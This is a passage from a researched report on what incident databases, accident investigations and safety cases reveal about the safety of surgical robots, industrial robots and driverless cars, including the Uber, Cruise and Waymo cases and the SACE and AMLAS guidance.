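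Studies differ even in how many reports they count in the database. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, fewer than Alemzadeh and colleagues found for 2013 alone. In one of its examples, a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, after which the patient died. The death is recorded in a database of device problems, although the description does not mention a fault in the robot.

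### AI added to a sinus navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery. It shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head but does not move the instruments. The company Acclarent added AI in 2021, after the device had been on sale for about three years, so there are reports from before and after the change.

According to Reuters' *Special Report* of February 2026, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Reports rose from roughly three a year to 25.

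Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Both have sued, and one lawsuit alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both patients, so the effect of the software cannot be separated from that of surgical technique in these two cases.

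Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner since 2024, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

The company is right that the reports do not establish a cause, but they do not show that the AI was harmless either. Reuters does not give the number of operations before and after the change, and several reports can describe one event. Publicity, lawsuits and recalls can also prompt reports. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists a recall that began in September 2023. Reports can also rise sharply for devices without AI. *Indication-Specific Adverse Events and Temporal Trends of Lumen-Apposing Metal Stents* found that annual reports about one metal stent rose from 144 in 2020 to 478 in 2025.

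It is also unclear which part of TruDi might have failed. The AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon selects. Most of the alleged errors concern the instruments' position, which a navigation system must track with or without AI. If the device saved its scans and tracking data, engineers could run them through the old and new software to see whether the displayed positions differ.

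Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming, and the others may have nothing to do with AI. In 16 reports, AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one, but outsiders cannot check that conclusion from the reports alone.

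AI can also make it less clear who should file a report. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, warn that it is unclear who is responsible for reporting when a device manufacturer and a software developer build a product together. In the TruDi lawsuits, Acclarent says that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it.

### Deaths and injuries at work

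US records of deaths at work are probably more complete than MAUDE, because officials actively collect death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news stories. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched these records for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined claims for medical costs and lost wages. A keyword search produced 2,399 candidate claims, and 1,076 remained after three reviewers read each description.

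| Source | Period | Events | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 | 64 (75 unknown) |

In the severe accidents, fixed robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. The injuries in the Ohio claims were much milder, and 85% of the claims involved no more than seven days off work. The claims also include injuries not caused by robot movement. The robot had no power in 202 claims, and 222 claims were for overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting robot parts.

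Of the 41 people who died, 24 were maintaining a robot. Layne could identify the task in 17 of these cases, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true number of maintenance deaths may be higher because some descriptions are very short. Studies in Sweden and Japan had already found that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, setup or repair, according to an OSHA manual.

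SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes an 18-year-old worker who died in December 2024 after entering a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor. The entrance sensors stopped the robot, but a coworker who did not know that anyone was inside reset it from the control panel. The usual protection is lockout, in which each person who enters puts a personal lock on the power switch so that nobody else can turn it on. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing the causes of robot accidents, sorted 42 entries from public accident records. In 11, someone had left out a safeguard such as lockout or a guard, and another seven were unexpected start-ups during maintenance.

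### Robots without fences

A fence protects people only while they are outside it. Many of the workers who died had a reason to get close to a robot that could still move, and a higher fence would not have removed that reason. Only ten of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, so the number of workers who were inside a guarded area is unknown.

Workers may be within reach of an unfenced robot all day, and no gate stops it when someone approaches. Many unfenced robots are slower and lighter than fenced ones or limit the force of contact, so they will not necessarily kill more people. Maintenance can still be dangerous, though. Layne mentions a laser-guided forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. A mobile robot that drives on as soon as its path is clear could hit the person who has just cleared the path. It would be safer for the robot to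 wait until that person has stepped away and deliberately restarted it.

The Ohio claims do not show whether cages reduce injuries. The robot was uncaged in 336 claims and caged in 150, and the descriptions in the other 590 were too vague to tell. If workers spent equal time near both kinds, the injury rate would be 2.2 times as high near uncaged robots as near caged ones. If they spent four times as long near uncaged robots, the rate would be 44% lower near uncaged robots. Suresh and colleagues also classed 76% of the claims as involving collaborative robots, but their definition includes applications such as welding and material handling, so it covers much more than robots with limited force.

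These claims cannot show whether the pain-based contact limits work in practice either, because the study does not record which robots met them. Falls, which the pain experiments left out, deserve more attention because claims for falls, slips and trips cost an average of $21,498 each, compared with $5,503 for contact with objects and equipment. The study does not report how many of these falls began with a push from a robot.

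Trends are just as hard to interpret. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. They could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some companies. The claims data also leave out most very large employers, which insure themselves, and some workers do not file claims for fear of retaliation. Layne's study found 19 US deaths in its first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many robots work near people in the United States.

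Accident counts from different countries are also hard to compare. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, or about 34 a year. All but 14 of the 369 were in manufacturing. Sanders and colleagues' US total comes to about ten a year, but it includes only severe injuries and leaves out states whose own agencies regulate workplace safety, such as California and Michigan.

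The three US studies end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, so they provide little evidence about the latest warehouse robots and none about the humanoids introduced since. Most of the deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots. Newer types may also be harder to find in the records. Layne notes that the search did not include "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot). Investigators in Washington State also search by keyword, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* says a standard classification of robot injuries would help. Without one, a clerk could record an injury from a falling humanoid under falling objects.

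### Finding unexpected faults

Reports are most useful when several describe the same unusual failure, because engineers can then look for the cause without knowing how often it happens. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, found 11 such reports among 140 about robots and navigation systems for joint replacement. The 11 reports, from January to April 2025, described the same fault in NAVIO/Cori, a handheld robot for knee surgery. Its software failed to warn the surgeon that a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, which makes a later fracture more likely.

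This was a common-cause failure of a safeguard, and a surgeon who relied on the warning might not have noticed that it was missing. Only one report mentions a consequence during surgery, a deep cut that the surgeon smoothed by hand. The fault was easy to overlook in the database because the 11 reports were spread over four categories, with only three under software. Seven have the same date, probably because the manufacturer sent them together, so a graph of reports over time would show a spike that had little to do with when the failures happened.

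Other Australian reports concern errors that the machine did not detect. Nine describe MAKO, a robotic arm that is supposed to keep the surgeon's tool inside a set boundary, cutting beyond the planned limits. In eight of the 15 reports about an older navigation system, the display did not match the result of the operation, and no error message appeared. Developers of more autonomous robots can use such cases to design tests, even if each has happened only a few times.

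The same reports cannot show which robot is safest. MAKO and ROSA, another robotic arm, have almost the same number of Australian reports, 45 and 46, but Rowe and Rowe had no reliable figures for how often surgeons used each one. The mix of problems also differs between databases. Hardware failures made up 56% of the events in US reports about hip robots, according to Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, but did not dominate the Australian reports.

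Even when the number of operations is known, comparing the rates of reported harm for two robots can mislead if reporting or patients differ. Hsieh and Huang found that reported injuries were 30 times as frequent with the da Vinci SP, a model that works through a single incision, as with the standard models, while reported deaths were six times as frequent. The SP may be riskier, but surgeons may also use it for different operations or report its minor injuries more often. The gap is large enough to justify an investigation, but it does not establish that the SP is 30 times as dangerous.

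Hsieh and Huang recommend registries, which enrol patients in advance and record successful operations as well as unsuccessful ones. Rowe and Rowe suggest linking injury reports to Australia's existing registry of joint replacements. Until such registries are in use, changes in reporting rules will continue to distort the counts. Manufacturers and other companies filed 137 of the 140 Australian reports, but hospitals there have also had to report since March 2026, so the number of reports will probably rise even if the robots are no more dangerous.

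## Investigations of single accidents and fleet-wide faults

Accident investigators try to explain why a particular person died, which can't be learned from a registry of how often machines harm people. They work backwards from the harm and look for everything that could have prevented it. This usually leads them to decisions that people made months earlier, such as how many staff to put in a test car. Crash statistics leave out these decisions, though a company can often change them more easily than it can improve its software.

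### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

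Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, like a car or a cyclist. In both cases it did not predict that she would cross in front of the Volvo, although she was walking towards its lane the whole time.

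The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid it, the car would have had to brake harder than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed, so the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because of concerns about false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. The car covered about 19 m in that second. The software then sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the severity of an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

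The recorded speeds show that the earlier errors mattered, because the car still had room to stop when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. It was just under 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even within Uber's limits on braking. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was only 22 m away. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would then have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

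The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds to one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's video, where the road looks very dark.

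The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had made such a failure more likely and more dangerous. The company had replaced two operators with one and rarely reviewed video of its operators, though it was able to. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which could have served as a separate safeguard, and had not fully replaced them. The NTSB traced Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

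Blaming only the operator would have left these problems in place. People tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that usually works, so Uber could have expected an operator to be distracted eventually. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention while driving, and kept the Volvo's braking available. It also changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it.

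Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is weak evidence that the software had improved more widely, because the engineers already knew which crash it had to avoid.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline, which counts from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

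| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters a crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car is accelerating towards it at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached 13.5 mph and is still accelerating |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software stops tracking her continuously |
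| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | After a wheel has spun against her body, the software begins to bring the car to a halt |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

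The Cruise car had two chances to reduce the harm, although it is true, as Cruise emphasised, that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman replies that the Nissan had just hit someone a few feet away, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, and that this was reason enough to slow down.

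The second chance came after the car had stopped and only had to stay where it was. Instead it began a fallback meant to reach a minimal risk condition. The software had misclassified the accident as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact. It had also misjudged the car's position and did not recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

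Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. It stopped the car because of the spinning wheel, without detecting that someone was underneath. If the wheel had not spun, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the system caused harm even though nothing in it had broken.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. The car may have moved so soon because Cruise had faced heavy criticism that summer when its stalled cars blocked streets. Emergency dispatchers learned of the accident from a bystander, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors called them.

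Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA both left out the dragging. On 3 October the company showed city officials the full video and discussed the dragging with them, but it gave reporters a video that ended at the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says Cruise did not disclose the dragging at their meeting that day. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, Cruise tried to play the full video in some meetings, but connection problems interfered and staff did not describe what the officials had missed. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but more than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time of the meetings.

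The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. On 2 November the company recalled 950 vehicles and finally described the dragging to NHTSA in writing. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Cruise kept its fleet on the road for three weeks after the accident, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. Every car with the same software could misread a collision and move off, so the company needed to consider every kind of accident in which that would be dangerous, not only the rare case of a pedestrian knocked from one car into the path of another.

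Cruise paid the investigators who produced these findings. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted. The timeline is still credible on the points that damage Cruise, since the company had little reason to invent them.

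### Waymo's school-bus recall

In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses because two parts of their software interacted unexpectedly. One was an existing feature that moved the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The other was a new way of predicting what other road users would do, which Waymo released on 20 August and which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

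Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. In Austin, one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

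Austin's school district reported five more violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day, but the company refused, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Waymo was still installing the correction until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet, and the five cases do not prove that it failed.

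The case of 12 January 2026, cited earlier as a possible leading indicator, came well after the update and had a different cause. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's logic for blocked buses could not have prevented this error.

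In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That shows that the problem continued, but the update may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the period after it is far longer. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, 60% would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The real numbers are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations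 since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

### How to verify a repair

Engineers can test whether they have removed the cause they found by replaying the original incidents with the corrected software and checking that the car now waits. They also need to count all improper passes after the update, whatever the cause, because a child is in the same danger whether the software or a remote agent made the mistake.

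The count has to run long enough to show whether an update has helped, and Austin's had not by mid-January. The city's school district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week in its letter of 20 November. By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If the November total was 19, as that average suggests, five more violations occurred in about five school weeks. At the old rate, seven or eight would have been expected, with a one in four chance of five or fewer.

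A large improvement also takes time to confirm. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 20 school weeks without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its Austin rate had fallen by 90%. It filed its recall about three weeks after finishing the update. Waymo could confirm an improvement sooner with data from its whole fleet, which it says encounters thousands of school buses a week (Education Week, 2026). Counting improper passes per encounter would also account for growth in the fleet.

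Waymo told Axios that it believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Human drivers are a low standard here, since five of them passed the same bus on 12 January. Matching them would not show that the repair had worked, because the recall was meant to correct a specific defect.

The problem with closed freeway lanes, described earlier, also returned after a repair. In April 2026, before the seven incidents of 18 May, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. In May, cars drove between cones instead, and the problem returned in the autumn despite the June update. Each repair may have dealt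 with the cases that prompted it without solving the general problem of recognising a closed lane. Rivers reports that Waymo still had no software remedy at the end of November.

According to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026), Waymo argues that recall procedures are poorly suited to software that changes continuously. But continuous change makes it more important to keep verifying that fixes work. The August release caused the school-bus fault by changing how an older feature behaved, and a later release could undo the correction in the same way. Waymo therefore needs to rerun the failed bus encounters on every new version.

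### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. She had got out of the last of five queuing cars and run into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. The company says the car braked to under 6 mph before the impact (Santa Monica Next, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School*, 2026). The girl had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote agent called the emergency services, and the car moved only after the agent sent it directions.

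Waymo argued that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder, which is plausible. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 3.6 m. A driver who began to brake 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo did would have hit her at about 14 mph, with over five times the energy. A driver who began to brake half a second later would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

This comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A driver who had seen the children and the queue of cars might have approached at 12 mph and, even with the same extra delay of 0.3 seconds, would have stopped before reaching the girl. The claim is therefore about how quickly the car reacted once she appeared, not whether its speed was suitable for the street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) addresses that question by examining whether the car was appropriately cautious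 near a school at drop-off time.

The impact happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. Whether it was depends on how quickly it was accelerating, because it had just turned the corner after dropping off a passenger. The NTSB has so far published only preliminary findings, which confirm the 17 mph figure but give no impact speed.

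### When a whole fleet stops

A single car that stops because its software is uncertain usually causes only a short delay. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions and in traffic. The company suspended its service. Its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo later said that a surge of these requests had delayed the responses.

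Suppose 25 remote agents can each answer one request a minute. An agent can reply almost at once if a single car asks for help, but if 300 cars stop at dark traffic lights within a few minutes, the last one waits about 12 minutes. The waiting cars also block other traffic, which may leave more cars needing help.

This resembles a common-cause failure, even though each car may have followed its instructions correctly. Tests of one car at one dark light would probably not reveal the problem, because remote staff would answer that car quickly. To find it, engineers would have to simulate hundreds of cars sharing the same streets and remote staff.

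Waymo could hire more agents, but it would need enough of them to handle a rare emergency. It could let cars cross dark junctions without an agent's approval, but that would remove a check on the cars' decisions. It could also limit how many cars enter an area without power and have the rest park before they reach a junction, but this would work only if the company reacted before the cars got stuck.

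Individual cars have also obstructed emergency crews. Koopman recounts that Cruise's cars did so repeatedly in San Francisco before the October 2023 accident. That August, one collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. A stalled taxi can also endanger people who are nowhere near it. If it delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in any comparison of crash rates.

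In November 2026 a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a California freeway. Rivers also describes Waymo's recall of 4,488 vehicles that might not stay stopped after obeying a police officer's hand signal to stop. Waymo had fixed the fault before filing the recall. San Francisco's mayor had already backed a bill in Congress on how driverless cars behave around emergency crews, after the power cut and further traffic jams on 4 July, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

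### Shared causes and the problem of hindsight

| Case | What the machine did | Safeguard that failed or fell short | Company decision under scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Kept reclassifying the pedestrian and mispredicted her path | Emergency braking and the operator | Using one operator and switching off the Volvo's own braking |
| Cruise | Misread the collision and moved off | The fallback, which added to the injury | Letting the car move before remote staff had looked |
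| School buses | Drove on while the bus was still stopped | Testing before release and, in January, the remote agent | Operating at school times during the repair |
| Santa Monica | Passed a queue of cars near a school at 17 mph | Braking, which softened the impact but came too late to prevent it | How cautiously cars drive near schools |
| Power cut | Waited at dark traffic lights | Remote staff, who had too many requests | Relying on remote confirmation during a widespread power cut |

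In the Cruise accident, the school-bus cases and the hand-signal recall, the car stopped or slowed as it should have but then moved off too soon, so faster reactions would not have helped. Deciding when to start again needs as much testing as emergency braking, and when it is safe to do so depends on why the car stopped. A car that may have someone underneath it should stay still until a person has checked, whereas a car at a dark traffic light may do more harm by waiting.

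Human backup failed in a different way each time. The Tempe operator was not watching, Cruise's remote staff connected too late, the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer, and Waymo's staff in San Francisco had too many requests. Adding a person to a design is therefore little evidence of safety until the company has measured how quickly and accurately that person responds, including when many cars need help at once.

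Five cases cannot show which causes are most common. Investigators and reporters choose accidents that are severe, unusual or well recorded. For example, Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, so violations near them are easier to find than mistakes near vehicles without cameras. The cases also leave out every time that pulling over prevented a second collision.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Anyone who knows that the Nissan will hit the pedestrian sees danger when she stops in front of it, but pedestrians often stop in the road without being hit. A rule that made cars brake hard every time a pedestrian stopped might cause more crashes, through rear-end collisions, than it prevented. Engineers can check this by running a proposed rule on thousands of hours of ordinary driving and counting the needless stops.

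Koopman's proposal that a car wait for remote staff after a collision does well on this test. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's cars had 372 crashes of any kind in about 50 million miles. If a car had waited two minutes after each one, the total delay would have been about 12 hours. The rule would need exceptions because a stopped car can be in danger on a fast road. But on city streets it would have had little downside, even judged by what was known before the San Francisco accident.

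## Safety cases and the decision to release

A company that adopts such a rule still has to decide whether the whole car is safe enough to release. No single crash rate, simulation or track test can settle that, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, such as "the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian", the evidence for each, and the reasons that evidence is good enough.

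According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing followed after disasters of their own. Regulators in these industries moved from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and asking companies to show how they would meet them. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. UN rules on automated driving also require manufacturers to submit a safety case. The drawback is that the company that writes the safety case profits if a regulator accepts it.

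### A small safety case for a shuttle

Imagine a driverless shuttle that carries passengers along a pedestrianised campus street at up to 4 m/s (9 mph). Its developer might start with these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Top claim: the shuttle is sufficiently safe on this street, in daylight, at up to 4 m/s | Claims 1 to 4 |
| 1. The cameras detect anyone in clear view at least 10 m away | 3,000 track trials with adult and child dummies, no misses |
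| 2. The shuttle stops within 5 m from full speed | 200 stops on wet paving, the longest 4.7 m |
| 3. It slows down wherever someone could step out less than 5 m ahead | Simulation of every doorway and parked van on the route, with a sample repeated on the track |
| 4. If the cameras miss someone, a separate laser scanner stops the shuttle | 300 trials with the cameras switched off, no failures |

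The argument links these results to the top claim. The shuttle travels 2 m during a 0.5-second delay and another 2.7 m while braking at 3 m/s², and the total of 4.7 m agrees with the longest measured stop. If the cameras detect a person at 10 m, the shuttle has about twice the distance it needs to stop. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a miss suggest that the cameras miss at most about one person in 1,000, and the scanner is the backup for those misses. A real safety case would need many more claims, for example about closing doors and about standing passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes.

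The case also assumes that the light on the street resembles the light in the trials. If the developer ran the trials in June, the cameras may never have been tested in the low sun of a November afternoon. The shuttle can help reveal this problem in service by recording every time the scanner stops it for a person the cameras missed. Six such stops in the first 1,000 encounters would be strong evidence against claim 1, because the chance of seeing that many at a miss rate of one in 1,000 is less than one in 1,000. The developer should decide before release how to respond to such a result, for example by taking the shuttle off the street when the sun is low.

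### The York guidance, stage by stage

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of building a safety case into eight stages, each of which produces part of the argument.

| Stage | What the developer does | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Describes where and when the system will operate and what it will meet there | Treats children and adults as separate groups |
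| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Works out which decisions could cause harm, and in which situations | Driving on with a person in the path |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Sets safety requirements for the whole system, with tighter limits after a fault | Drives slowly to a safe place if the long-range sensors fail |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divides these requirements among the parts without losing their purpose | Allows the computer 0.5 seconds and requires 3 m/s² from the brakes |
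| 5. Design | Chooses a design that can meet the requirements, and has someone independent review it | Adds a laser scanner |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for new dangers that the design creates | Cameras misjudge the distance to the footpath in low sun |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Shows that the system notices when it leaves its limits, and stays safe | Pulls in when heavy rain starts |
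| 8. Verification | Tests, simulates or proves that the system meets its requirements, and justifies the choice of method | Runs the track trials in claims 1 to 4 |

In stage 2, engineers consider each decision the machine can make against both the actual situation and what the machine detects. A robot that does not detect an object in its path and drives on will hit it, an error that better sensors would prevent. A car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who does not exist may be hit from behind. A machine can also make a bad decision when it has detected the situation correctly. For example, better sensors would not help an insulin pump that registers a rise in blood sugar but leaves the dose unchanged.

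For stage 6, Hawkins and colleagues adapt a method from conventional safety engineering in which a team applies a list of prompt words to each part of the design. For a camera system, "less" means detecting fewer objects than are present, and "other than" means misclassifying an object. The guidance adds "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. Considering "intermittent" might have led Uber's engineers to ask what happened to a pedestrian's predicted path each time the software reclassified her.

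Stage 7 covers the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). A machine sometimes cannot measure a limit directly and has to use a substitute. In one example, a car with rain-sensing wipers treats the rainfall limit as reached when the wipers switch to their fastest setting. This is acceptable because they reach that setting before the rain is too heavy for the car to handle. A car may also cross a limit without warning, for example when a flash flood arrives too suddenly to avoid.

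The July 2026 version mainly revises stage 8, which now requires the developer to write a plan explaining why the chosen tests cover enough of the operating context and why the test site or simulator is realistic enough. Hawkins and colleagues advise using mathematical proof cautiously and combining it with tests, because a proof applies only to a model of the machine.

The guidance covers only work done before release, focuses on a single machine, and relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". These limits matter for a fleet. For example, a developer could complete all eight stages for one taxi without considering what happens when 300 of them stop at unlit traffic lights.

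### Extending the case to learned components

SACE stops at the level of components. For those that use machine learning, York has companion guidance called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure on a model.
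3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train and test the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Install it in the system and test it there.

Much can go wrong in the second stage. In the guidance's example, a car 50 m from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. A neural network outputs boxes around objects, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A network could satisfy this rule and still miss a pedestrian, because the rule applies only to boxes the network outputs. The developer therefore needs a separate limit on missed pedestrians, and has to show that the two rules together cover what the car has to do.

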